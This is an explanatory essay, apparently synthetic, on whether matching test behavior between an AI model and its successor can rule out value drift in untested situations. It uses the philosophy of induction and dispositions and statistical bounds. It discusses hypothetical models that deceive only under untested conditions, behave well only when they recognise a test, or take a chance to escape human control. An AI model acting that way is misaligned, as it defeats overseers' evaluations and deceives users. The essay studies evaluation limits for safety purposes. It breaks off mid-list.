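# Whether comparing the behavior of two AI models can rule out value drift in situations nobody anticipated

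## What is being compared and what ruling out drift would mean

Before an AI company replaces one model with another, it needs to know whether the new model will behave like the old one. The most direct check is a behavioral comparison, in which the developer gives both models the same inputs and sees whether their outputs agree. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test prompts through the model it currently trusts (the predecessor) and the model that would replace it (the successor). The prompts include medical questions, programming jobs, attempts to extract instructions for weapons, and long tasks in which the model handles somebody's files. Reviewers judge the two answers equivalent in every case. The wording sometimes differs, but the successor refuses every request that the predecessor refused.

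The successor may still differ from the predecessor in a situation unlike any of the 10,000 prompts. If the difference concerns what the model aims at or refuses to do, it is value drift. Whether the comparison can rule out such drift depends partly on what the two models are and partly on how strictly one defines "rule out".

### How a successor comes about

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its behavior is determined by its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each internal unit acts on the next. A training algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The first and largest stage of training, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base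 model.

In pre-training, a language model is trained to predict how a piece of text continues. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) likens the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine, which can already serve as a crude assistant when given a dialogue between a user and an assistant to continue. Developers then use post-training to shape how that assistant responds. They train the model on chosen examples, or reward some outputs and penalize others, so that helpful answers become more likely and harmful ones less likely.

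A developer can make a successor by training an existing model further, which avoids repeating pre-training, or by training a new model from scratch. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes training from scratch as the most resource-intensive route, one that only a small number of organizations take. The paper also covers a case in between, distillation, in which a new "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". If the developer distilled the successor from the predecessor, training has already pushed the two towards agreement on inputs like those in the training set, so a test on similar inputs mostly confirms that the training worked.

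The behavioral comparison does not include information about how the successor was made. A record of ten thousand matching answers would look the same whether the successor was a lightly retrained copy of the earlier model or a new network trained from scratch.

### Behavior, dispositions and values

A model's behavior is what it did with the inputs it received, while a disposition is what it would do in a given situation, whether or not that situation ever arises. A model that would refuse to empty a customer's bank account at a stranger's request has that disposition even if no stranger asks. A trained network's weights fix the probability of each output for every possible input, including inputs that nobody will ever type. So there is a fact about what the successor would do in an untested situation, even if it is hard to find out.

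"Situation" has a broad meaning here. In the essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines an AI's input to include its whole environment, its history and its available options, as well as the text it receives. The same written request can therefore create different situations for a model that can only reply and a model that can move money.

People disagree about whether a network has values. We can avoid that dispute by defining drift as a difference in the dispositions that express what each model aims at or refuses to do. If drift meant a difference in observed behavior, 10,000 matching answers would rule it out by definition, and "no drift" would only mean "no difference on the tests". If it meant a difference in some inner state, the developer would need a theory of that state to know what to look for.

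The definition does not always clearly separate drift from a change in ability. A successor that writes shorter answers, or solves an equation its predecessor could not, differs in style or skill and has not drifted. But suppose the predecessor never broke into a server because it lacked the ability, and the successor has the ability and does so. The two may have the same aims, and it is hard to tell from their behavior alone whether the aims changed or only the skill.

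### Three meanings of "rule out"

In the strictest sense, ruling out drift means showing that it is logically impossible for two models to match on those 10,000 prompts and differ elsewhere. No finite set of tests can show this, because of the problem of induction.

A bound on probability is a weaker claim. It means that, with a given degree of confidence, the rate of some failure in a defined population of inputs is below a given number. Failures can still occur within that limit.

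Ruling out drift can also mean having enough confidence to decide whether to release the successor. How much evidence that takes depends on how much harm a failure would do and what would be lost by keeping the predecessor. The same test results might be enough to release a model that suggests recipes but far too little to release one with access to a power grid's control software. Carlsmith points out that an AI needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable one. This standard is looser than logical exclusion, but a probability bound doesn't necessarily meet it, because the bound may apply to the wrong population or still allow too many failures.

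### What 10,000 matches establish

In medicine, when an event has not happened in *n* cases and *n* is above 30, a simple rule puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability at 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single complication.

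Let *p* be the share of the test distribution, the population of inputs from which the developer draws its tests, on which the two models differ in a way that counts as drift. A random draw shows no such difference with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent draws all show none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 10,000 draws, that is about 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, the developer would see no drift in 10,000 draws less than one time in twenty.

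This bound is informative, but it still allows up to 300 failures per million inputs. It also assumes that the test prompts are independent, which they often aren't. If the developer wrote 100 templates and filled each in 100 ways, and the models' agreement depends only on the template, then the sample contains only 100 independent draws, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%.

"95% confidence" also does not mean a 95% probability that this particular successor's failure rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires a prior, an assumption about which failure rates were likely before the tests. Two textbook priors meant to express ignorance give different estimates from the same 10,000 clean results: about 0.01% if every rate was equally likely beforehand, and about 0.005% under the Jeffreys prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such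 priors can give conflicting advice, and that relying on a cautious upper bound may lead to a worse decision. For example, a developer who compares upper bounds will favor whichever model has had more testing, usually the predecessor, even when the successor is safer. The paper recommends building all the available information into the prior, which for a successor model would include how the developer made it.

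For value drift, the most important limit of the rule is that it applies only to the population sampled. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, ties the rule to the patients whom a trial studied and notes that it also works for subgroups by age or sex. In the running example, if 100 of the 10,000 prompts concern medical emergencies, the bound for medical emergencies is 3%. If none of them concern a model that discovers fraud by its own operator, then *n* is zero for that subgroup and (1 − *p*)⁰ equals 1 for any *p* below 1, so the data exclude no rate of disagreement, and the two models could disagree in every such case.

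*p* is the total probability that the test distribution assigns to inputs on which the models differ. An input with zero probability adds nothing to *p*, even if the models differ on it, and drawing ten million prompts from that distribution instead of ten thousand would still miss it. The bound applies to real use only to the extent that real use resembles the tests. If no input is more than *k* times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in the tests. If an input occurs in use but has zero probability in the tests, no finite *k* meets this condition.

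Replaying real conversations is a good way to keep *k* small. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), did this at OpenAI for several models of the GPT-5 series. They took users' conversations with a deployed model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. This removes at least one large difference between tests and use. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real traffic, it labeled about 99% to 100% of those from standard test suites as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. If a successor behaves differently when nothing marks an input as a test, replayed traffic therefore contains many inputs that could reveal the difference, while a standard suite contains almost none.

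The method can also find failures nobody had listed. Applied in retrospect, the audit would have caught GPT-5.1 using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. But this unforeseen behavior occurred in familiar conversations, which the sample already contained.

Even samples this large can miss rare failures. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 items of GPT-5.4's traffic, their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior was about 0.003%. The rule of three would give about a seventh of that, but they assumed that the audit was sure to notice a behavior only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. For the replay method, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical floor at one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has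 roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues add that their forecasts hold for the traffic they sampled and are not evidence of robustness to abrupt changes in a model's capabilities.

### Why some situations go untested

Carlsmith uses "accessible behavioral profile" to mean an AI's behavior across all the inputs that are both safe and available for testing, and imagines a button that displays a summary of it on demand. Ten thousand prompts are a small sample of such a profile. Even if the developer had complete records of both models' profiles, rather than summaries, and found them identical, the values could still have drifted in ways that appear only on inputs outside those profiles.

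Some inputs are left out of testing because they are too dangerous to stage. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". At some point people may have to rely on an AI to turn down a real chance to escape their control. Testing that directly means giving the AI such a chance, and if the AI takes it, there may be no second attempt. So developers have to train and test on safe inputs and hope that good conduct carries over to dangerous ones. They can stage a fake chance to escape, but a capable AI may recognize that it is fake, and Carlsmith does not think anyone can count on this method.

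Replacing a model makes the difficulty worse. Success with the predecessor is some evidence that the developer's methods work, but it does not test the successor. As capability grows, fewer inputs are safe. For example, an open internet connection may be safe to give the predecessor but dangerous to give a successor that is better at hacking. The developer can safely compare the two models only on inputs that are safe for both, so the range of possible comparisons narrows as the successor becomes more capable and less like its predecessor.

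Other inputs would be safe to use, but nobody can produce them yet. Carlsmith's examples include a world in which somebody has cured cancer or factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge for code-breakers. A tester who doesn't have the true factors can't convincingly fake the second, because a model can multiply any proposed factors and check the result. Tasks that take months or need very expensive equipment are less of a problem, since a developer can run a few of them. But after five trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

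When a situation is too dangerous to test or unavailable, the tester at least knows what is missing and can study similar situations. Carlsmith imagines a developer who cannot test an AI with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. The developer could keep fans of several other teams out of training, see how the AI behaves when it first meets them, and expect much the same behavior with Dolphins fans. This works because the developer already knows that the AI hasn't been tested with Dolphins fans.

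Nobody has built a stand-in for an unanticipated situation or estimated how often it will occur, and nobody will be watching for it when it arrives. Carlsmith expects new capabilities in particular to bring dynamics that nobody could have foreseen or studied, and suspects that some of this uncertainty can never be removed. The situation need not be exotic, or even dangerous to test. It might be a combination of a new tool, a change in the law and an odd request from a user, which the developer could have tested for a few cents if anyone had thought of it.

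## Why agreement in tested cases does not entail agreement elsewhere

A developer with 10,000 matching answers from a model and its successor wants to conclude that the two will also act alike when a new tool, a change in the law and an odd request first occur together. Philosophers call this inference inductive because it goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. They have mostly studied it through examples about bread, emeralds and sums, but their arguments apply to AI models almost unchanged.

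### Hume's problem

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reasoning takes us from "all the bread I have eaten nourished me" to "the next loaf will nourish me". He published one version of his argument in 1739 and a shorter one in 1748, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. Adapted from the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, with tests in place of bread, it runs as follows:

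1. Every argument is either demonstrative, using abstract reasoning alone, or probable, relying on experience.
2. The step from tested to untested cases presupposes that untested cases resemble tested ones.
3. A demonstrative argument can establish only what it would be a contradiction to deny.
4. It is no contradiction to deny that untested cases resemble tested ones.
5. Any probable argument for the resemblance already presupposes it.
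6. An argument may not presuppose what it sets out to prove.
7. So no argument supports the resemblance, and no chain of reasoning leads from the tests to the untested case.

Hume wrote that "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". A programmer could easily show the same for AI models by copying the predecessor and adding a line of code that reverses the copy's answer whenever a prompt contains one particular 40-digit number. Unless the test set included that number, the two models would agree on all 10,000 test prompts but differ on any prompt that contained it.

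The developer could appeal to experience instead, but this relies on the kind of assumption the developer was trying to support. Suppose the company has replaced nine models, and each successor passed the comparison and then behaved well in use. That good record bears on the tenth replacement only if the tenth resembles the other nine.

Hume did not think people should stop expecting bread to nourish them. He held that such expectations come from habit, a kind of natural instinct that may be less prone to error than slow reasoning. Some scholars, including Don Garrett and David Owen, read him as describing how the mind works rather than condemning the inference as unjustified. Even on that reading, the developer cannot get from the test results to their conclusion by reasoning alone.

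Most large samples closely match the populations they come from, which is a fact of arithmetic. The philosophers Donald Williams, in 1947, and David Stove, in 1986, argued from this that a given large sample probably matches its population, without assuming that nature is uniform. Ian Hacking pointed out that the arithmetic shows that a method of estimating from samples is usually right, but not how credible the estimate from one particular sample is. Judging that takes a prior, just as it did for the 95% bound on the successor's failure rate. Even if Williams and Stove were right, their argument, like that bound, would apply only to the population sampled.

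Other philosophers accept that the argument from experience is circular but deny that this kind of circularity is harmful. James Van Cleve and David Papineau reject arguments that include their conclusion among their premises, but defend those that use a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable. Their defense draws on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable method produced it, whether or not the believer can prove the method reliable. Marc Lange describes a related thought, that a fundamental form of reasoning has nothing more basic to rest on, so perhaps all one can ask is that it support its own reliability. Deduction also has nothing more basic to rest on. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts *p* and accepts that *p* implies *q*, but still declines to conclude *q*, and Achilles cannot persuade it by adding premises.

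Critics answer that bad rules can also be used to justify themselves. A "counterinductivist", who expects the future to reverse the past, can reason that counterinduction has usually failed and will therefore succeed from now on. Papineau concedes that the inductive argument for induction cannot persuade a skeptic and says it is "not supposed to do very much". Defenders of the argument see it as a check that our beliefs are consistent.

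Reliabilism narrows the developer's question from induction in general to one method, which is to expect two models that match on 10,000 prompts to match in a new kind of situation too. The developer's belief is justified if that method is in fact reliable and unjustified if it isn't, though the developer may feel equally confident either way. Reliabilism accepts this possibility, but a board deciding whether to release the successor would want some evidence of whether the method is reliable. Few model replacements so far have produced a record of how models behaved in situations nobody had foreseen.

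### Grue and "honest until"

The future resembles the past in some respects and not in others. Someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far has no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one. In 1955, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point with an invented color word. An object is "grue" if it is green and somebody observes it before a certain time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Let *t* be some date in the future. Goodman's argument is then:

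1. All the emeralds anyone has observed so far are green.
2. By the definition, all of them are also grue.
3. If "all observed emeralds are such-and-such, so all emeralds are" is a good inference whatever word fills the gap, the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally.
4. The two hypotheses conflict, since an emerald first observed after *t* would be green on one and blue on the other.
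5. So the form of the inference and the observations do not settle what to expect. One also needs a ground for using "green" rather than "grue".

A similar word is easy to define for AI models. Let *C* be a condition that held in none of the 10,000 tests, for example that the model has found proof of fraud by its own operator. A model is "*C*-honest" if it is honest whenever *C* does not hold and deceptive whenever it does. A *C*-honest model would also have given every honest answer that the successor gave in testing. Its weights need not change for it to start deceiving when *C* comes about, just as a grue emerald need not turn blue at *t*.

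If both models are *C*-honest, there has been no drift between them, although both would deceive their users. Drift requires one to be honest and the other *C*-honest. The predecessor has usually been in use for months, so the developer may have seen how it handled conditions that arose in that time. The successor has no such record, and comparing the two models on the original 10,000 prompts does not provide one.

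Goodman argued that what counts as a simple definition depends on the words one starts with. This is a reply to the obvious objection that "*C*-honest" is a trick because its definition, unlike that of "honest", has a condition built into it. Goodman used a second invented word, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before *t*, and bleen otherwise", and would think "green" was the odd one.

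Some values of *C* are also ordinary. For example, *C* could be the condition that nothing marks the input as a test. OpenAI's replay experiment suggested that this condition is almost never met in a standard test suite.

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in none, and he held that this history makes "green" the right word to project onto new cases. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this solution is inadequate. Applying it to AI models also requires deciding whose history counts. "Honest" is thoroughly entrenched as a description of people, but it has been applied to language models for only a few years, and only to earlier models than the one in question. It is also unclear why our habits of speech should constrain what a network does.

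Another reply appeals to facts about the world instead of facts about language. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) includes the unnaturalness of "grue" among the possible explanations of what is wrong with it. The best-known defender of such a view is the philosopher David Lewis, who held that some properties are natural: things that share them really are alike, whatever words people use. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not, so we should base inductions on green. This reply is more useful to a developer because it raises a question about the network. Perhaps something inside the successor makes its answers honest across all kinds of situations, in which case "honest" describes a real similarity. But perhaps the similarity that training produced is closer to "gives answers that reviewers approve of", which coincides with honesty when reviewers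 can check. If reviewers could check every tested case, matching answers cannot show which of these is true.

The philosopher John Norton denies that there is any general rule of induction. On his material theory, facts about the particular subject justify each good induction. His best-known example contrasts bismuth with wax. A chemist who measures the melting point of a few samples of bismuth can infer the melting point of all bismuth, because samples of one element have the same structure. The chemist can infer much less from a few samples of wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two inferences have the same form, but the chemistry justifies only the one about bismuth.

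If Norton is right, Hume's circle disappears, because inductions do not all depend on a single principle of uniformity. Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha have identified a mistake in Hume's argument here, since every induction can presuppose something without all inductions presupposing the same thing. A regress remains, because somebody had to learn each local fact by another induction, which relied on another fact. Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly, while Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn think it still leads to skepticism. A developer can apply the theory without settling that dispute, by asking what fact about these two networks would justify the induction, as atomic structure does for bismuth.

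### Plus, quus and the limits of dispositions

Goodman's argument concerns what the evidence supports. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings a more radical argument, about whether there is any fact for the evidence to support. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Define a function "quus" that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A skeptic replies that the person has always meant quus by "plus", so the answer that fits their past usage is 5. The argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* presents it, has roughly these steps:

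1. If the person meant plus rather than quus, some fact about them makes it so.
2. Their past answers are not that fact, because every one of them fits both functions.
3. Instructions they had in mind are not that fact, because the skeptic can reinterpret those too. If the instruction was to count marbles, perhaps by "count" they meant "quount".
4. Their dispositions to answer are not that fact, because dispositions are finite, include errors, and show only what the person would answer, never what they ought to answer.
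5. The other candidates fail in similar ways.
6. So no fact makes it the case that they meant plus.

Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's observation that he gave himself "only a finite number of examples instantiating this function". The 10,000 prompts are also a finite set of examples. If the successor refused to help with theft in every test, its record fits both "refuse to help with theft" and "refuse to help with theft in cases of the kinds tested, and help otherwise".

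Appealing to dispositions does not answer the skeptic, because they cover some cases that never arise but not all of them. Nobody lives long enough to add two numbers that would each take a century to read out, so nobody has a disposition to give their sum. The skeptic can define a function that differs from addition only for numbers that large. One could say that the person would give the sum if they had a bigger brain and a longer life. Kripke answered that nobody knows what such changes would do to a person, who might go insane instead. A language model also accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, and a developer who asks what it would do with ten times the memory is asking about a different model.

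Errors cause a separate problem. Suppose someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. If their dispositions determine what they mean, they are correctly computing some other function, even though we would like to say that they mean plus and are making a mistake.

Kripke's argument gives no reason to doubt that there is a fact about what the successor would do, since its weights settle that. But it does cast doubt on inferring what the model aims at from what it would do. Suppose the successor, in some untested case, sends a customer's records to a stranger. The same output could come from misapplying the predecessor's rule about privacy, which would be a failure of skill, or from correctly applying a different rule, which would be value drift.

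In defending dispositions against Kripke, Simon Blackburn appealed to a wider range of them. A person who adds wrongly, for example, is usually also disposed to withdraw the answer after checking it. A developer can test for this by asking the successor to review what it did. If it identifies the disclosure as a breach and acts differently on a second attempt, that is some evidence of a mistake rather than value drift. The evidence is weaker than it would be with a person, because training may have taught the model to apologize whenever anyone questions it.

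Kripke also attributed to Wittgenstein a "skeptical solution" that resembles a behavioral comparison. On this view, we may say that someone means plus when their answers agree with ours in enough cases, and no deeper fact about them has to back this up. A developer could apply the same standard and say that two models have the same values once they have agreed often enough. But the standard only covers when the developer may say this. It doesn't rule out later disagreement, and if the models did disagree, the developer would have to withdraw the claim.

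Kowalenko (2003), in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, treats grue and quus as versions of one problem, how to choose a curve through a set of data points. Many curves fit all the points but differ elsewhere. The philosopher Marcus Arvan has argued against relying on alignment tests because a language model could have learned any of a vast number of functions. Mathematicians have proved related results about what can be inferred about an agent's goals from its behavior.

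### Dispositions that change under test

A claim about what a system would do in a given situation is a conditional of the form "if this happened, the system would do that." Philosophers long thought that dispositions were nothing more than such conditionals. Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* gives the example of a live wire. On this view, to say that the wire is live at noon is to say that if a conductor touched it at noon, it would conduct electricity.

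C. B. Martin published a counterexample in 1994. He imagined a machine, the "electro-fink", that makes a dead wire live the instant a conductor touches it. The conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, current would flow" is true, yet the wire is dead as long as nobody touches it. A reversed machine makes a live wire dead the instant a conductor touches it, so the untouched wire is live although the conditional is false. David Lewis (1997) points out in *Finkish Dispositions* that the reversed machine could be as ordinary as a fast circuit breaker. He calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as someone tested it.

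Lewis adds the case of a sorcerer who leaves a fragile glass alone but is ready to cast a spell that will toughen it the moment anything strikes it. The glass would not break, but Lewis holds that it is still fragile, because it is exactly like the other glasses from its production line. In other cases the disposition stays in place and something else blocks its effect. Mark Johnston and others say that an antidote "masks" a poison's disposition to kill. Lewis would rather describe the poison more carefully, as something that kills if a person swallows it without the antidote.

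Lewis's own analysis locates a disposition in a thing's intrinsic properties, those it has because of how it is in itself and not its surroundings. Something is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if it has an intrinsic property *B* such that, if *s* occurred and the thing kept *B* for long enough, *s* and *B* would together cause *r*, with no other intrinsic property needed to complete the cause. The fragile glass has such a property, even though the spell would remove it. In *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, Gundersen (2017) reports an objection by Alexander Bird and Sungho Choi that masks and mimics (things that only imitate a disposition) still produce counterexamples to this analysis.

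Lewis holds that a thing's dispositions depend on its intrinsic properties. His example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to bother only because he has a very large brother. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to the brother. Similarly, AI companies often run a model behind a filter that blocks harmful outputs. If the developer compares two models behind the same filter, their matching refusals may show only that the filter works. The successor could have lost the predecessor's disposition to refuse, and nobody would notice until a customer ran it without the filter.

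Suppose a successor refuses to help with theft only when it recognizes a test. Whether it has the good disposition depends on how the stimulus is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions describes a two-step approach that begins by translating an everyday word such as "poisonous" into a definite stimulus and response. If the stimulus is "a request for help with theft, in what looks like a test", the successor is disposed to refuse. If the stimulus is any request for help with theft, it is not, because the request would not bring about a refusal without signs of a test.

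This successor resembles Martin's dead wire, with one important difference. Martin's electro-fink responds to any conductor, so the wire would shock a careless child as surely as it would move an electrician's meter. Someone who tested the wire would be wrong about its state but right about the danger. The successor is like a wire whose electro-fink responds only to meters. The developer may wrongly believe that the successor's good disposition was there all along. That mistake would be harmless if the disposition appeared whenever it was needed, but it is harmful if testing brings out the good conduct and real use does not.

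A network with frozen weights may have no finkish dispositions at all, if everything the model receives counts as the stimulus. The weights stay the same throughout the test, so the model neither gains nor loses a disposition, and only the input changes. Models that keep notes between sessions, or that developers continue to train on their behavior in use, come closer to having finkish dispositions, because the lead-up to a situation could change the property that good conduct depended on.

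How much the reason for good conduct matters depends on another of Lewis's distinctions, between words that describe how an outcome comes about and words that describe only the outcome. He imagines a Hater of Styrofoam who hears a styrofoam dish being struck and comes to tear it apart. Calling the dish fragile would be misleading at best, because fragile things break by a more direct process. HIV, however, is a lethal virus even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defenses against other infections. "Honest" seems to work like "fragile", since few people would call a model honest if it told the truth only because it expected a check. "Safe" works more like "lethal", because only the outcome counts. A developer who cares about safety can therefore accept a successor that behaves well for the wrong reason, so long as that reason is present wherever the model works. The developer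 has to learn what the reason is to find out whether this condition holds.

### Bridges and friends

If these arguments refute the developer, they seem to refute everyone who relies on past behavior. A bridge that has carried 10,000 trucks might be strong only until Tuesday, and a friend who has kept every secret might be loyal only until some condition that hasn't yet come up. Yet people cross bridges and confide in friends, and it would be strange to call them unreasonable. An argument that applies equally to all these cases gives no special reason to worry about AI models.

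Some philosophers would dismiss the general worry about induction. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Peter Strawson's view that the demand to justify induction rests on a conceptual misunderstanding. He suggested that we can ask whether a particular law is legal, but that it makes no sense to ask whether the whole legal system is. Similarly, he thought it makes no sense to ask whether induction is reasonable, because proportioning one's beliefs to the evidence is part of what "reasonable" means.

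The objection succeeds against anyone who cites Hume alone as a reason not to release a successor. Hume, Goodman and Kripke show that no set of test results logically excludes drift, but they also show that no record of safe crossings logically excludes the collapse of a bridge. Yet even if, as Strawson replies, induction as a whole needs no defense, a particular induction can be poor, like the inference from a few samples of wax. The engineer's inference that the bridge will hold is good because of everything the engineer knows besides the record of trucks that crossed it safely.

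Engineers can learn a great deal from load-testing a bridge. Steel follows known laws that don't depend on the color of a truck or the day of the week. A span that holds a 40-ton truck will also hold a 30-ton truck in the same position, so one heavy test covers many lighter ones. Even so, engineers can miss something. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State fell in November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of much stronger winds, but not for the way a moderate wind could make the deck twist.

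When we trust a friend, we rely on facts about people. A friend has a human body and human needs, grew up among other people, and has been tired, frightened and tempted in front of us without either of us planning it. We also know roughly what tends to break loyalty. Friends still betray each other, but these facts help us judge which conditions are worth worrying about.

A developer has less of this kind of knowledge about a successor. A bridge that holds a heavy load will also hold lighter ones, but nobody has found a similar order among prompts, where passing a hard one would ensure passing all the easier ones. Developers also train models on inputs much like their tests, so good results may partly reflect that training. Unlike a bridge, a model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use. Developers also change their models on purpose, so a fact established about one generation may no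 longer hold for the next, whereas the bismuth in next year's samples will be the same as this year's.

In other ways the developer is better placed than the engineer or the friend. The developer can inspect every weight, run the same model on the same input a thousand times, change one word and run it again, or make an exact copy for an experiment it would never try on the original. Language models also learned from a vast amount of human writing, which gives some reason to expect that human words such as "honest" fit them better than an arbitrary machine.

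The difference between a network and a bridge is how much people know about each, and further research could narrow that gap. The gap also varies from one successor to another. If a lightly retrained copy of the predecessor matches it in ten thousand tests, that may justify more confidence than the same result from a network trained from scratch, provided someone can explain why light retraining would leave untested behavior unchanged.

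## Theorems on what behavior can reveal about an agent

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much matching answers add to what a developer already believed. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the developer starts with three hypotheses about the predecessor and the successor:

- They behave the same everywhere (probability 0.5).
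- They have a hidden difference: they agree on every input the tests could contain but differ somewhere else (0.1).
- They have a visible difference, on 1% of test inputs (0.4).

The developer runs the first 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts, and the models agree on all of them. The developer then multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of this result under that hypothesis, and rescales the products to add up to 1. With a visible difference, the chance of 1,000 agreements in a row would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the probability of a visible difference falls from 40% to about 0.003%. Agreement was certain under the other two hypotheses, so their products stay at 0.5 and 0.1. After rescaling, the probability that the models are the same everywhere is 83.3%, and the probability of a hidden difference is 16.7%.

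A hidden difference is now more likely than it was before the tests, because the tests ruled out a third hypothesis and so made both remaining ones more likely. The odds of sameness against a hidden difference are still 5 to 1, as they were at the start. Running the other 9,000 prompts, or even nine million more, wouldn't change those odds.

A developer who had started with a 50% probability that the models are the same and only a 0.1% probability of a hidden difference would finish the same tests 99.8% sure that they are the same. So the same test results can justify near certainty or only moderate confidence, depending on the starting probabilities. To change the odds between the two hypotheses, the developer needs evidence that is more likely under one than under the other, such as facts about how the successor was made.

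Many real differences show up in tests, but only rarely. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip. By the rule of three, 10,000 prompts are ample for finding a difference that appears on one test input in 1,000. But about 90% of the time, they would miss a difference that appears on one test input in 100,000.

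Srivastava also proves a lower bound on the error of any estimate of how much harm a model will do in use. Suppose a safe model and a dangerous one differ on a share ε of test inputs and a share δ of inputs in use, and the dangerous one does extra harm *L* on those inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. After *m* random tests, the estimate for at least one of the two models will be off by an average of at least (δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ. With ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.2, *L* = 1 and 10,000 tests, that is 4.5 percentage points. If ε is zero, the tests never show the difference, and the bound stays at 5 points however many tests the developer runs.

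### Hypotheses that no test separates

A hypothesis about a model's values implies a probability for every record a test could produce. Two hypotheses are "normatively indistinguishable" under a test if they imply the same probability for every such record but different behavior outside the test. In the example above, the hypothesis that the models are the same and the hypothesis that they have a hidden difference are normatively indistinguishable.

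A short theorem states when this happens. It has three assumptions:

1. The tester observes the model in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The model can respond to anything in its input that goes along with being tested, such as the format of a prompt.
3. The hypotheses under consideration include two on which the model acts alike in all the tested interactions and differently in others.

No analysis of the test results can therefore tell those two hypotheses apart. The probability of a whole record is the product of the probabilities of its steps, some of which depend on the tester and some on the model. Each step has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the whole record does too. Any rule for reaching a verdict from the record will then have the same chance of reaching a given verdict whichever hypothesis is true.

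The third assumption, that there are two hypotheses on which the model behaves identically under test, nearly implies the conclusion that the test can't separate them. The proof adds only that agreement at every step produces agreement over whole records. The important question is whether the assumption holds for a real successor, and that depends on what "include" means.

The assumption is safe if it means only that such a model could exist. A copy of the predecessor with one added line of code would be such a model, and ordinary fine-tuning has produced a language model that behaves one way when its instructions indicate a test and another way when they don't. But a possible hypothesis can still deserve a probability of one in a billion. The theorem shows that tests cannot lower the probability of a hidden difference relative to that of no difference. It gives no reason to start the probability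 of a hidden difference at 10% rather than 0.1%. The no-free-lunch theorems, which treat all possible functions alike, don't give a reason for trained networks either.

The second assumption can hold to a greater or lesser degree. If the model's inputs do not differ between tests and use, its average behavior cannot differ either. Let *I* be the information, in nats, that an input carries about whether it is a test, when the input is equally likely to come from tests or use. Let *V* be the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any set of actions. Then *V* ≤ √(2*I*). This bound is one reason to replay real conversations, as OpenAI did, instead of relying on standard test suites.

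However, the bound guarantees similar behavior only if the leak is very small. Telling tests from use every time takes about 0.69 nats, but a leak of only 0.005 nats allows a difference of 10 percentage points. The bound also limits only average behavior. If one conversation in a million is of a kind that never occurs in tests, a model could behave completely differently in all of those conversations and shift its average by no more than one in a million.

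### What the record of a competent agent excludes

The indistinguishability theorem allows the model to be almost any function. An agent that understands its surroundings and competently pursues a known goal is more predictable than that, and Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much more. They describe the agent by a world model, which is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others and on factors nobody observes. The agent doesn't have to contain such a model literally, as long as it acts as if it did. Their main results rest on three assumptions:

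- The agent takes whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to its world model.
- Observers know what the agent's utility is and can measure it.
- The agent is "grounded" in the environment where observers watch it: its world model gives the right probabilities there for the consequences of every decision.

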